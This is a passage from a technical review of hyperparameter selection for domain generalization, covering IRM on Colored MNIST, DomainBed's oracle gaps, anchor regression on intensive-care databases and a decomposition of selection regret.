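When the 90% or the 80% environment is the test environment, the training environments include the reversed one, and their colour correlations nearly cancel out. Colour agrees with the label for 45% of the pooled training images when the 90% environment is held out, and for exactly 50% when the 80% environment is held out. Colour is then almost useless for prediction, so ERM learns shape without any invariance penalty and comes close to the 75% limit. IRM does no better because it has nothing left to correct. Pooled validation works well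 in both cases.

Leave-one-environment-out cross-validation loses more than 20 points in the same two cases. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not explain this, but it may happen because the procedure favours settings under which the model learns nothing. Suppose the 90% environment is the test environment. One model trains on the 80% environment alone, learns colour and scores 10% in the reversed environment. Another trains on the reversed environment alone, learns the opposite colour rule and scores 20% in the 80% environment. A setting that lets the models learn well therefore averages 15%, whereas one that prevents learning averages about 50% and is selected. The final model, trained with that setting on both training environments, also learns nothing, which is consistent with IRM's scores of 49.3% and 49.5%.

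For IRM, an extremely large $\lambda$ could be such a setting. ERM has no invariance penalty but shows the same pattern, so poor values of other hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, probably can have the same effect.

In these two cases, a shape predictor would score 75% on the left-out environment, higher than any other predictor. The procedure fails because an inner fit on a single environment cannot find that predictor. When the reversed environment is the test environment, colour predicts better than shape on the left-out environments, so a shape predictor would lose even if an inner fit found it.

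The benchmark was designed for the reversed environment, where both rules do equally badly, at about 10%. Leaving environments out trails pooled validation by 15.5 points on average, but this gap comes entirely from the other two environments. The overall averages are therefore weak evidence of which rule copes better with a misleading feature.

Occasionally, selecting a useless model even improves the result. MMD, a method that aligns the distributions of features across environments, scored 22.8% in the reversed environment under leave-one-environment-out cross-validation, with a standard error of 10.5 over three repetitions. Two repetitions at 10% and one at 48% would produce almost exactly these numbers. In the third repetition, cross-validation probably selected a network that had learned very little, which was far better than one that had learned colour.

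The oracle results show that the search had found better models. In the reversed environment, selecting with test labels raised ERM's accuracy from 10.0% to 30.0%, still worse than guessing, but raised IRM's from 10.1% to 65.2%. At least one of IRM's 20 candidates relied mostly on shape, and neither of the other two rules selected it. This environment accounts for almost all of the 18-point gap between IRM's average accuracy with oracle selection (70.2%) and without it (51.8%).

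### How the original experiment chose its hyperparameters

Arjovsky and colleagues reported 66.9% for IRM, which is close to DomainBed's oracle result of 65.2% and also relied on test data. They drew hyperparameters at random, trained a network with each draw and kept the one whose lowest accuracy across the training and test environments was highest, according to Kamath and colleagues. This criterion rules out a network that relies on colour, because its lowest accuracy is about 10%. The hyperparameters for ERM were arbitrary, which Kamath and colleagues consider a significant advantage for IRM.

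They therefore trained 100 networks with each method, drawing the hyperparameters from the original distribution, and looked at the whole range of results. IRM's networks had clearly lower test losses than ERM's, so its advantage did not come from selection alone. They also marked the network that an experimenter without test data would have chosen. They assumed this was the one with the lowest training objective, which for IRM they computed with $\lambda=10^6$. In the reversed environment, the chosen network did notably worse than a predictor that always outputs zero.

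This result adds to DomainBed's because it tests a different selection criterion. Pooled validation ignores invariance, whereas the score used here included the penalty and gave it enormous weight. The network with the best score was still bad. However, this was a single choice from 100 networks, and other ways of scoring invariance might work better.

Kamath and colleagues also show that a larger $\lambda$ is not always safer. They reduced the label noise from 25% to 10% and let colour agree with the label for 80% of the images in one training environment and 75% in the other. Shape is then the stronger signal, so all sensible predictors classify by shape and have the same accuracy. They differ only in how much colour changes their confidence, which affects the loss.

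| Predictor | Loss, colour agrees 80% | Loss, colour agrees 75% | Loss, colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM ($\lambda=0$) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRMv1 as $\lambda\to\infty$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Shape only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As $\lambda$ grows, the solution relies more on colour, and the loss in the reversed environment rises from 0.28 to 0.38. This happens because IRMv1 penalises a predictor only when rescaling its output would lower the loss. Some predictors combine shape and colour so that rescaling does not help in any environment, even though the relation between their output and the label changes across environments. Training with the strongest penalty selects one of these because it has a lower training loss than a predictor that uses shape alone.

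In this example, adding any number of training environments would not change the predictor that the penalty leads to, provided colour agrees with the label for more than 72% of images in each. The shape-only predictor is not the solution at either end of the range of $\lambda$, so the limitation comes from the penalty, and no rule for selecting $\lambda$ can remove it.

Sampling noise puts an upper limit on $\lambda$. In a finite sample, even a truly stable relation looks slightly different in each environment. Kamath and colleagues simulated this by shifting the probabilities in three training environments by at most half a percentage point. For moderate $\lambda$ the solution barely changed, but beyond a certain value it suddenly became the predictor that always outputs zero. They suggest that $\lambda$ should grow with the sample size at a suitable rate. The collapse also reduces accuracy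 to chance in the training environments, so pooled validation can rule out a $\lambda$ that is far too large, although on Colored MNIST it cannot detect one that is too small.

In another experiment in the same paper, Arjovsky and colleagues chose $\lambda$ without using test data. They generated artificial data in three training environments, numbered 0.2, 2 and 5 according to the amount of noise, and selected $\lambda$ by performance in environment 5. They report that IRM recovered the true weights more accurately than ERM did in all eight variants of the task. Because environment 5 is the most extreme, it may have been a better test of large shifts than an average over all three.

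### What the training data cannot settle

A better selection rule could avoid some of these failures, but no rule can avoid them all. Suppose we train on the two original environments, and the pool contains a weak penalty, which gives the colour predictor, and a strong one, which gives the shape predictor. Colour agrees with the label for 85% of images in one possible test environment and for 10% in another.

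| Penalty | Accuracy if colour agrees 85% | Accuracy if colour agrees 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 85 | 10 | 65 |
| Strong | 75 | 75 | 10 |

As in the toy example with three hospitals, the training data are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only those data makes the same choice in both and is wrong in one.

Choosing at random reduces the largest expected regret only a little, from 10 points to about 8.7. If a rule picks the strong penalty with probability $q$, its expected regret is $10q$ points in the first environment and $65(1-q)$ in the second. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $q=13/15$.

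The choice depends on how likely a reversal is. The weak penalty loses 65 points relative to the strong one if a reversal happens, and the strong penalty loses 10 relative to the weak one if it doesn't. If a reversal has probability $p$, the weak penalty averages $85-75p$ and the strong one averages 75, so the strong penalty is better when $p$ exceeds 13%. Someone who considers a reversal almost impossible should choose the weak penalty, which lets the model use colour, and cross-validation selects it.

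The accuracy of the colour predictor changes by 10 points between the two training environments, while that of the shape predictor stays the same. IRM penalises reliance on a relation that changes between environments, because it could change much more in an unseen one. Cross-validation compares only the accuracies, and the colour predictor is more accurate than the shape predictor even in its worse training environment. Both approaches are reasonable, since cross-validation is designed for average performance and IRM for the worst case. An experimenter who trains with an invariance penalty and then selects $\lambda$ by average accuracy is pursuing both goals at once, and on Colored MNIST the selection step removes the effect of the penalty.

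Enforcing invariance also assumes that a relation that is stable in training stays stable elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues consider families of environments described by a parameter, such as the strength of the link between colour and label. If the distribution is only required to change continuously with the parameter, even infinitely many training environments from one part of the range may not be enough to identify which relations hold in the rest. If it changes analytically, so that its behaviour on a small interval determines its behaviour everywhere, two environments are almost always enough for finite sets of inputs and labels. Colored MNIST changes analytically, so its training data can identify shape as the stable signal, but they can't show whether the next environment will justify giving up 10 points of accuracy for stability.

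Stability may not identify a single predictor either. In another of their constructions, two predictors each have a stable relation to the label. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the second has a loss of $0.47+0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between environments from $-1/6$ to $1/3$. If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, the second predictor has the lower loss in all of them, but its loss can approach 0.50 in a new environment.

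### Anchor regression and the size of future shifts

In Colored MNIST, the training environments differ by 10 points in how often colour agrees with the label, and the reversed environment lies 70 points beyond the nearer one. Anchor regression has a parameter for how large future shifts are relative to past ones. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) applied anchor regression to hospital data in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*.

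Vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, are an example of the problem. Their effect on blood pressure should be the same at every hospital. But doctors give them to severely ill patients, so their use is also associated with higher mortality, and the strength of that association depends on each hospital's treatment policy. A model that relies on it may fail at a hospital with a different policy.

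For patient $i$ with features $x_i$ and outcome $y_i$, let $r_i = y_i - x_i^\top\beta$ be the prediction error. Let $\bar r_e$ be the mean error over the $n_e$ patients in environment $e$. Anchor regression chooses the coefficients

$$\hat\beta(\gamma)=\arg\min_\beta\sum_{e=1}^{m}\Big[\sum_{i\in e} r_i^2+(\gamma-1)\,n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2}\Big],\qquad \gamma\ge 1.$$

At $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary least squares. The sum of squared errors in an environment equals the spread around the mean error plus $n_e\bar r_e^{\,2}$, so the expression in brackets can also take the form

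$$\sum_{i\in e}(r_i-\bar r_e)^2+\gamma\,n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2}.$$

Anchor regression therefore leaves the errors within each hospital unchanged and multiplies the part shared across a whole hospital by $\gamma$. In the linear theory behind the method, the solution minimises the worst-case error over new environments whose shifts go in the same directions as those in the training data but are larger, with $\gamma$ setting how much larger. The mean errors are squared, so $\gamma=4$ corresponds to errors twice as large as in training, and $\gamma=100$ to errors ten times as large.

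This gives $\gamma$ a meaning that IRM's $\lambda$ lacks. It also shows that cross-validation can estimate the $\gamma$ suited to shifts like those among the training hospitals. When a hospital is left out, its shift relative to the others is usually about as large as the shifts among them, so a $\gamma$ near 1 should do well. The next hospital's shift may not be of similar size.

### Nine intensive-care databases

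Londschien and colleagues used nine intensive-care databases from three continents, covering about 400,000 patients. Six, from the United States and Europe, were the core. The other three were deliberately different: a children's hospital in China, a Chinese database containing only patients with suspected infections, and a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser records. They trained the models for each core database on the other five, and the models for the three different databases on all six core ones.

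One of the four tasks was to predict the level of creatinine, an indicator of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. The models were linear anchor regression and a new variant, anchor boosting, which applies the same loss to an ensemble of decision trees. The theoretical guarantee covers only the linear version.

For creatinine, anchor boosting with $\gamma>1$ reduced the squared error by about 1% on four databases and about 3% on the children's hospital. The linear version reduced it by 1 to 3% on three databases, including the children's hospital. These reductions are for values of $\gamma$ that do well on the test data, so they are closer to oracle results than to what a hospital would get if it had to choose $\gamma$ itself.

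Londschien and colleagues also express these gains, which look small as percentages, in numbers of patients. They asked how many patients the new hospital would need in order to train a model, on its own data alone, that performs as well as the model trained elsewhere. On several databases, a good choice of $\gamma$ roughly doubled this number. The gains were generally largest where the number was low to begin with, which is where the outside data had been least useful.

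Leave-one-environment-out cross-validation typically chose a $\gamma$ between 1 and 4. Londschien and colleagues judge this reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three databases that differ from them. Every inner fit had at least four databases to compare, so the penalty was working properly. But the core databases resemble one another more than they resemble a children's hospital, and leaving them out one at a time measures only the shifts among them.

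Choosing $\gamma$ to minimise error on the worst left-out database would suit anchor regression better, since the method aims to minimise worst-case error. But some databases are harder to predict for every model, and these differences in difficulty are much larger than the gains from choosing $\gamma$ well. This criterion could therefore tune $\gamma$ on a database that is noisy rather than on the one with the largest shift.

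The penalty can use different groups from the environments that cross-validation leaves out. Londschien and colleagues also tried grouping patients by characteristics such as admission type, ward, insurance and year within each database, and by diagnosis codes. When they predicted lactate, another blood value, linear anchor regression with $\gamma>1$ could reduce the error on three of the databases with every grouping. This suggests that a laboratory with only two hospitals could use wards as the groups in the penalty, so that there are still groups to compare when one hospital is left out. This works only if differences between wards resemble differences between hospitals, and cross-validation with two hospitals is a weak test of that.

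### Why $\gamma$ needs tuning together with the complexity penalty

Instead of cross-validating, one can set $\gamma$ from prior knowledge, as "Anchor regression: heterogeneous data meet causality" suggests. Someone who expects shifts at a new hospital to be three times as large as those among the training hospitals would use $\gamma=9$.

Londschien and colleagues found that the best $\gamma$ for a new database depends on how strongly the model's complexity is penalised, which makes $\gamma$ harder to choose. With 100 to 200 features, they penalised the linear model's complexity with an elastic net, which combines the absolute and squared sizes of the coefficients. They tried three penalty strengths, each ten times the one before, and the best $\gamma$ fell roughly tenfold at each step. They saw this for both creatinine and lactate, and know of no earlier work that observed or explained it.

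The two penalties may partly have the same effect. Smaller coefficients make predictions depend less on every feature, including those whose relation to the outcome changes between hospitals, so the invariance penalty has less to correct. This does not explain why the trade-off is so close to one for one. With anchor boosting, changing the number or depth of the trees had no clear effect on the best $\gamma$, so the pattern may be specific to linear models.

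For linear models, the best $\gamma$ thus depends on the elastic-net strength as well as the expected size of the shift. If 9 is the right value at one elastic-net strength, about 0.9 would be right at ten times that strength. That is below the minimum of 1, so the model would need no invariance penalty. The range from 1 to 4 selected by cross-validation also depends on Londschien and colleagues' default settings for the other hyperparameters.

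Searching over both strengths together is therefore safer. With three elastic-net strengths, seven values of $\gamma$ and six training databases, leave-one-environment-out cross-validation requires 127 fits, which take little compute for a linear model. A joint search prevents a mismatch between the two penalties, but its scores still come from the same six databases, so they cannot be used to predict how much larger the next shift will be.

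## How large the oracle gap is and what it shows

Colored MNIST, with its deliberately misleading colours, is an extreme case. On ordinary image benchmarks, the oracle gap is usually a few points. How much a gap of that size matters depends on how far apart the candidates were and how much of it a selection rule could have closed without test labels.

### DomainBed's averages

Later work usually starts from the figures reported by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who applied all three rules to the same 20 random settings for each algorithm and test environment. They repeated the study twice with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so their standard errors include variation from the search as well as from training. The table gives ERM's accuracy in unseen environments, in per cent, and the oracle's lead over leave-one-environment-out cross-validation, in percentage points.

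| Benchmark | Pooled | Leave-one-out | Oracle | Oracle minus leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 | 24.3 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 1.0 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 | 3.8 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 | −0.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 | 6.5 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 | 0.8 |
| Average of all seven | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 5.1 |
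| Average without Colored MNIST | 69.5 | 68.7 | 70.7 | 2.0 |

Colored MNIST alone contributes two thirds of the 5.1-point gap between cross-validation and the oracle, largely because each inner fit there is trained on only one environment. On the other six benchmarks, cross-validation averages 2.0 points below the oracle, and pooled validation averages 1.2 points below. Terra Incognita and PACS account for most of that 2.0-point gap, and on each of the other four benchmarks the gap is at most one point.

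Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reran all the experiments for the ICLR 2021 version, which covers fourteen algorithms. ERM's average accuracy is 66.6% with pooled validation, 63.2% with leave-one-environment-out cross-validation and 68.7% with the oracle. Without Colored MNIST, the gap between cross-validation and the oracle is 2.9 points, up from 2.0 in the earlier version. Almost all of the increase comes from Terra Incognita, where accuracy fell from 46.2% to 41.4% with cross-validation but barely changed with the oracle.

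The first version reported a standard error of 0.2 for that 46.2%, which would make a drop of almost five points very unlikely. A change in the code may have caused the drop, but three repetitions are also too few to estimate a standard error well, and 0.2 was probably much too small. Also leaving out Terra Incognita gives a gap of 1.1 points in both versions.

For all fourteen algorithms, including ERM, pooled validation has a higher average than leave-one-environment-out cross-validation. Without Colored MNIST, it is still ahead for thirteen, and its average lead is 1.3 points. The exception is Group DRO, which gives more weight to environments with high loss. For that algorithm, cross-validation leads by 0.1 points. The fourteen results are not independent, because the algorithms share the same benchmarks and many can behave almost exactly like ERM.

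Li and colleagues found that leaving environments out worked better for their linear models, and they attributed DomainBed's contrary result partly to a search over too few settings. In the published version of the DomainBed paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that running more than 20 settings did not significantly improve their results, which is some evidence against this explanation. However, the two rules differ by only about a point, and a change that small could easily fail to reach significance.

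### Gaps on other kinds of data

In *HAROOD*, the benchmark for recognising activities from sensor readings, oracle selection scored nearly 2 points higher than pooled validation across sixteen methods. The ranking of the methods stayed mostly the same, though ERM moved from eleventh to eighth with one type of network. Oracle selection used the same test data to choose settings and to report results, so some of its lead is due to chance. For ERM, the lead is also unrelated to regularisation strength, because the 20 settings combined five learning rates with four batch sizes and kept weight decay fixed.

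Choosing when to stop training can leave a larger shortfall. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* compared checkpoints saved every 100 steps over 10,000 steps. Selecting checkpoints by accuracy in the training environments achieved 53% of the gain available to an oracle when the test environment was a new dataset, and 26% when it was a new position of the phone on the body. A simple classifier could tell the positions apart more easily than the datasets, so the shortfall was larger where the shift was larger. But the oracle picks the best of 100 checkpoints per run, so some of its advantage may be due to chance.

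In medical imaging, *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026) found an average oracle gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 10.6. It studied domain adaptation, an easier setting in which unlabelled test images are available. The 6.4-point average is for the best scoring method in each scenario, which was identified using test labels. A hospital without labels would have to choose a scoring method without knowing which was best, and would probably have a larger gap. The candidate models also came from several algorithms, which usually makes them more varied than models that differ only in $\lambda$.

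### A rule designed on two benchmarks and tested on two others

DomainBed compared rules that researchers had proposed in advance. In a preprint, Zaveri later asked whether a rule improved using test results from some benchmarks would also do better on benchmarks not used to design it.

Zaveri began with a smaller experiment on PACS and on product reviews from four categories, allowing each rule up to 100 candidates per test environment and repeating every search ten times. The new rule scored candidates by an equal mixture of the mean and the minimum left-out accuracy. With an adaptive search, accuracy was 0.12 points lower than with pooled validation on PACS (95% interval for the difference −1.03 to 0.83) and 0.34 points lower on the reviews (−0.65 to −0.05). Giving the minimum less weight raised accuracy by 0.31 points on PACS, with an interval that included zero, and lowered it by 0.41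 points on the reviews. These figures, like all of Zaveri's below, are for balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies.

For the main study, Zaveri gave all rules the same 64 settings per task, where a task is a benchmark with one of its environments as the test environment. The settings varied two learning-rate parameters, weight decay, dropout, label smoothing and an optimiser momentum parameter. Each run trained a new output layer and the last block of a small pretrained network for 200 steps.

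On the eight tasks from VLCS and Office-Home, Zaveri measured the test accuracy of all 64 candidates and used the results to design one rule. It keeps the 16 candidates with the highest pooled-validation scores and selects the one whose left-out accuracies have the highest mean minus standard deviation. Zaveri fixed this rule before training anything on Terra Incognita or SVIRO, which together have 14 test environments. For these environments, Zaveri averaged the selection scores over three training runs and the final accuracies over five. The table gives the new rule's accuracy minus that of pooled validation, in points.

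| Benchmark | Average difference | Wins | Losses | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | +0.444 | 2 | 2 | 2.725 | 0.658 |
| SVIRO | −0.251 | 3 | 7 | 2.553 | 4.272 |
| Both, with equal weight | +0.097 | 5 | 9 | | |

The 95% interval for the overall difference runs from −0.685 to 0.960 points, which is compatible with a modest gain or a modest loss and does not establish that the two rules are equally good. The sign of the estimate depends on the averaging method. The difference is +0.10 when averaged over the two benchmarks but −0.05 when averaged over the 14 environments. Each benchmark's average is also sensitive to a single environment. Terra Incognita's would be −0.32 without its best camera location, and SVIRO's would be +0.20 without its worst vehicle.

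In all 14 tasks, the new rule chose a candidate with a better left-out score than pooled validation's choice. It could not have chosen one with a worse score, because pooled validation's top-ranked candidate is always on the shortlist. But only five of the 14 choices were more accurate than pooled validation's in the test environment. All five came from the top eight of the pooled-validation ranking, where the new rule's choice was less accurate three times. When the rule chose from lower down, its choice was less accurate all six times. Zaveri noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it is a reason to test a shorter shortlist on new benchmarks but not yet evidence that one would work.

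Much of the variation between environments may be training noise. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs of the same setting was typically 2.3 points on Terra Incognita and 1.2 on SVIRO. If runs are independent, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points on Terra Incognita and 0.7 on SVIRO. Ten of the 14 differences are smaller than the standard error for their benchmark.

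Leaving environments out did help the linear models of Li and colleagues on these two benchmarks, mainly by avoiding penalties that were far too weak. Zaveri's experiment may have offered few such mistakes to avoid, because 200 training steps leave little time for severe overfitting and the shortlist removes candidates that do badly in familiar environments. The short training also limits how far the experiment's result generalises. On Terra Incognita, the candidates chosen by pooled validation reached only 20% to 31%.

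Zaveri later compared ten rules on all four benchmarks, and none did well enough to justify another test. Zaveri also tried choosing a rule on three benchmarks and applying it to the fourth. Compared with always using pooled validation, this changed accuracy by −1.86 points on VLCS, +0.20 on Office-Home, +0.21 on Terra Incognita and −0.25 on SVIRO, an average loss of 0.43 points. Choosing a rule from data is also a selection problem, with benchmarks in place of environments, and four benchmarks are a very small sample.

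### Ranking candidates and choosing one

Zaveri measured every candidate on VLCS and Office-Home, so those results show both how well each score ranked the whole pool and how good its first choice was. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The first three columns of numbers give the average correlation over tasks, and the last gives the average regret in points.

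| Score | VLCS | Office-Home | Both | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 0.806 | 0.941 | 0.874 | 0.943 |
| Mean left-out accuracy | 0.668 | 0.980 | 0.824 | 2.063 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.524 | 0.969 | 0.747 | 1.161 |

Pooled validation and mean left-out accuracy have similar correlations, yet the second has more than twice the regret. Mean minus standard deviation has the lowest correlation, but its regret is only slightly above that of pooled validation. (This is the score applied to all 64 candidates, without the shortlist.)

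Correlation and regret can differ this much because correlation gives all 64 candidates equal weight, while regret depends only on the one ranked first. A score can therefore reach a high correlation by identifying the many poor settings, yet be little help in choosing one good setting. For example, a score that orders the 64 candidates perfectly except for reversing the best 16 has a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true order, but it selects the sixteenth-best candidate. A score that puts the best candidate first and orders the other 63 at random has zero regret, but its expected correlation is only 0.05.

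The regrets are probably too high. Zaveri measured each candidate's test accuracy with two training runs and compared the selected candidate with the best of the 64 measured accuracies, which is inflated by luck. If all 64 candidates were equally good and accuracy varied between runs as much as on SVIRO, the best two-run average would be about 1.9 points above the true value. This does not affect comparisons between the scores, because all three regrets are measured against the same maximum. But the comparisons cover only eight tasks, and Zaveri had used the same tasks to design the rule.

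### When a small gap means little

A selection rule can have a small regret without selecting well. If all candidates in a pool lie between 80.0% and 80.4%, no rule can have a regret above 0.4 points, and choosing at random would do almost as well as the oracle. A rule with a regret of 2 points in a pool that ranges from 50% to 80% selects much better.

Zaveri's pools did vary, with the best candidate between 2.8 and 9.5 points better than the median one in each of the eight tasks. Always choosing a median candidate would therefore have scored at least 2.8 points below the best on average, compared with 0.9 for pooled validation and 2.1 for mean left-out accuracy.

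DomainBed's averages lack such a reference point. On VLCS, ERM scored 77.4% with pooled validation and 77.8% with the oracle. Pooled validation may have selected very well, or the 20 networks may have had similar accuracy. The average accuracy of all 20, which is the expected result of choosing at random, would help to show which explanation is right.

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) divides the selected training run's shortfall from the best run by the distance between the best and worst runs, and sets the result to zero if all runs are equal. This makes pools with different spreads comparable, but a single very poor run can distort the result. In a pool that ranges from 78% to 80%, selecting a run with 79% gives a scaled shortfall of 0.5. Adding a run with 40% reduces this to 0.025, although the selection has not improved. Dividing by the distance from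 the best run to the median is safer, because one bad run barely moves the median.

In that benchmark, the best run is the one with the smallest difference between training accuracy and accuracy on shifted images. A network that does badly on both can have a very small difference, so a small shortfall on this measure does not guarantee a useful model.

### Splitting the regret into three parts

The regret of leave-one-environment-out cross-validation has three causes that call for different remedies. To separate them, fix the $m$ training environments and let $A_t(\lambda)$ be the true accuracy, in test environment $t$, of the final model trained with strength $\lambda$ on all of them. Four strengths from the candidate pool matter:

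- $\lambda_t$ gives the final model with the highest accuracy in $t$, and is the choice of an exact oracle.
- $\lambda_m$ gives the final model with the highest average accuracy over all environments in the meta-distribution $Q$.
- $\lambda_{m-1}$ is best on average over $Q$ for the inner models, each of which trains on $m-1$ environments.
- $\hat\lambda$ is the strength that cross-validation actually selects, using the inner models' measured accuracies in the $m$ left-out environments.

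The regret is then

$$A_t(\lambda_t)-A_t(\hat\lambda)=\big[A_t(\lambda_t)-A_t(\lambda_m)\big]+\big[A_t(\lambda_m)-A_t(\lambda_{m-1})\big]+\big[A_t(\lambda_{m-1})-A_t(\hat\lambda)\big].$$

The equation is exact because the two intermediate accuracies cancel. The first bracket is the accuracy lost by not knowing the test environment, the second is the loss from tuning for one fewer training environment, and the third is the loss from noisy scores. Every accuracy is that of a final model trained on all $m$ environments, and they differ only in how the strength was chosen.

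The performance loss from not knowing the test environment is never negative, because $\lambda_t$ is by definition the best strength for $t$. Either of the other performance losses can be negative in a single test environment, as an invented example with three strengths shows (all figures are percentages).

| Strength | Final model in $t$ | Final model, average over $Q$ | Inner models, average over $Q$ | Cross-validation score |
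|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | **84** | 74 | 69 | 68 |
| 0.1 | 81 | **76** | 72 | **74** |
| 1 | 77 | 75 | **73** | 71 |

Here $\lambda_t=0.01$, $\lambda_m=0.1$, $\lambda_{m-1}=1$ and $\hat\lambda=0.1$. The regret is $84-81=3$ points, which splits into $3+4-4$. Tuning for one fewer environment would have made the penalty too strong, but noise in the scores happened to move the choice back to 0.1. The last two terms would switch signs if strength 1 performed better than 0.1 in the test environment.

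Averaging over all test environments in $Q$ removes some of this ambiguity. The average loss from tuning for one environment fewer cannot be negative, because $\lambda_m$ has the highest average accuracy. In the example, this loss is $76-75=1$ point. The average loss from noise can still be negative if the noise corrects the other error, as in the example, where it is $75-76=-1$ point. The sum of the two average losses cannot be negative, and it is the most that a better rule could recover without information about $t$.

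The gap for pooled validation can be split in a similar way, with $\lambda_{m-1}$ replaced by the strength that is best for new examples from the training environments. The second part of the gap then comes from tuning for familiar environments. It can be large, as with Colored MNIST's reversed colours, but pooled validation scores are usually less noisy than cross-validation scores. If the extra noise in cross-validation lowers accuracy more than tuning for familiar environments does, that would explain pooled validation's small lead in DomainBed. The published averages are consistent with this explanation, but nobody has measured the two effects separately.

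### An experiment that would measure each part

Measuring the three costs takes many labelled environments. Suppose a research group has data from thirty hospitals, and uses three for training and 27 for testing. With 20 strengths, it could proceed as follows:

1. Train a final model on the three training hospitals with each strength, and measure its accuracy at all 27 test hospitals. The best strength for each test hospital estimates $\lambda_t$, and the one with the best average estimates $\lambda_m$. Comparing the two gives the cost of not knowing the test environment.
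2. Train inner models on each pair of training hospitals, and measure their accuracy at the same 27 hospitals. The strength with the best average estimates $\lambda_{m-1}$. Comparing the final models for $\lambda_m$ and $\lambda_{m-1}$ gives the cost of tuning for one environment fewer.
3. Score the inner models only at the training hospital they left out, as an ordinary laboratory would have to, and select $\hat\lambda$. Comparing the final models for $\lambda_{m-1}$ and $\hat\lambda$ gives the cost of noise.

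The group would then repeat the procedure with other sets of three training hospitals. Each set requires 20 final fits and 60 inner fits, so labels are likely to be a bigger obstacle than computation.

To keep chance from biasing these estimates, the group should choose $\lambda_t$ on half of each test hospital's examples and measure accuracy on the other half. For the two averages, it should choose the strength on some test hospitals and measure accuracy on others. Several training runs per setting would help separate real differences between strengths from training noise. Labelling more examples at the left-out hospitals would show how much of the accuracy lost to noise comes from having too few examples there. The rest would come from having only three hospitals or from the randomness of training.

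Most image benchmarks have too few environments to split the regret into its parts. With four environments, training on three leaves only one for testing, which is not enough to determine which strength is best on average. Zaveri's complete results for VLCS and Office-Home therefore include only total regrets. SVIRO has ten vehicles, which would allow three for training and seven for testing.

The nearest existing measurement of the first cost comes from Yu and colleagues, who found that leakage fell by at most 0.54 points when three test environments shared one setting. This probably understates the cost, because the oracle could still fit the shared setting to those three environments, although leakage also includes some luck.

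### What an oracle gap cannot show

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that the oracle leads pooled validation by 2.3 points for ERM, although the averages in their table differ by 2.1. They take this lead as a sign that better selection rules are possible. Such rules may well exist, but the lead does not establish that they do. If most of it comes from the oracle's access to the test environment, even the best possible rule using only training environments would recover little of it.

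The absence of a gap doesn't prove that selection was good. When the oracle's scores are noisy, the oracle may also miss the best candidate. The measured gap is the other rule's regret minus the oracle's, so if both regrets are 3 points, the gap is zero. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried limiting the oracle to a few test examples instead of limiting its queries, but gave this up because the results varied too much.

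The gap and the regret also depend on which strengths are in the pool. If every strength in the pool is too weak, the oracle picks the strongest, and the regret may be close to zero even though a strength outside the pool would have been much better. A small gap does not imply an accurate model either, because all the candidates may be poor.

Most published gaps cannot be attributed to regularisation strength, because other hyperparameters varied too. DomainBed varied the learning rate and batch size along with weight decay and dropout, and Zaveri varied six hyperparameters. If the oracle picks a network with a higher learning rate and a weaker penalty, either difference may have produced its advantage. Li and colleagues varied only $C$ in their linear models, but their published comparison is between leaving environments out and pooled validation, rather than with oracle selection.

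### How well pre-training already covers the test images

Accuracy on these benchmarks also depends on the pretrained network, which no selection rule controls. Nearly all the networks in these experiments started from weights trained on a large collection of images, and some test environments resemble that collection more than others. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that replacing an 18-layer pretrained network with a 50-layer one in DomainBed raised ERM's average accuracy by 3.7 points. That is more than the difference between selection rules on most benchmarks.

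Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, examined this dependence with CLIP, a type of network trained on captioned images to give an image and its caption similar representations. Before any training on the benchmark, they measured each test image's alignment, meaning how similar its representation was to that of a phrase naming the correct class, such as "a photo of a dog".

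After fine-tuning on the training environments, accuracy was close to zero for some of the images that pre-training had linked least well to the right words, and close to perfect for those it had linked best. This alignment between images and words predicted accuracy better than resemblance to the nearest image in the pre-training collection did.

Teterwak and colleagues then took the test images of five DomainBed benchmarks and discarded those with very low alignment, many of which had wrong labels, and those with very high alignment, which often contained text naming the class. They divided the rest into well aligned and poorly aligned images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. CLIPood is a fine-tuning method that keeps the network's weights and outputs close to those of the pretrained network.

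| Model | Well aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, no fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on the test environment too | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Poorly aligned images are harder for every model, including the one trained on labelled data from the test environment. (Teterwak and colleagues call that model an oracle, but it is unrelated to oracle selection.) But difficulty does not explain the whole drop in accuracy, because CLIPood trails that model by 6.3 points on well aligned images and by 18.7 on poorly aligned ones. Teterwak and colleagues set the dividing line where accuracy started to rise, so the contrast partly reflects their choice.

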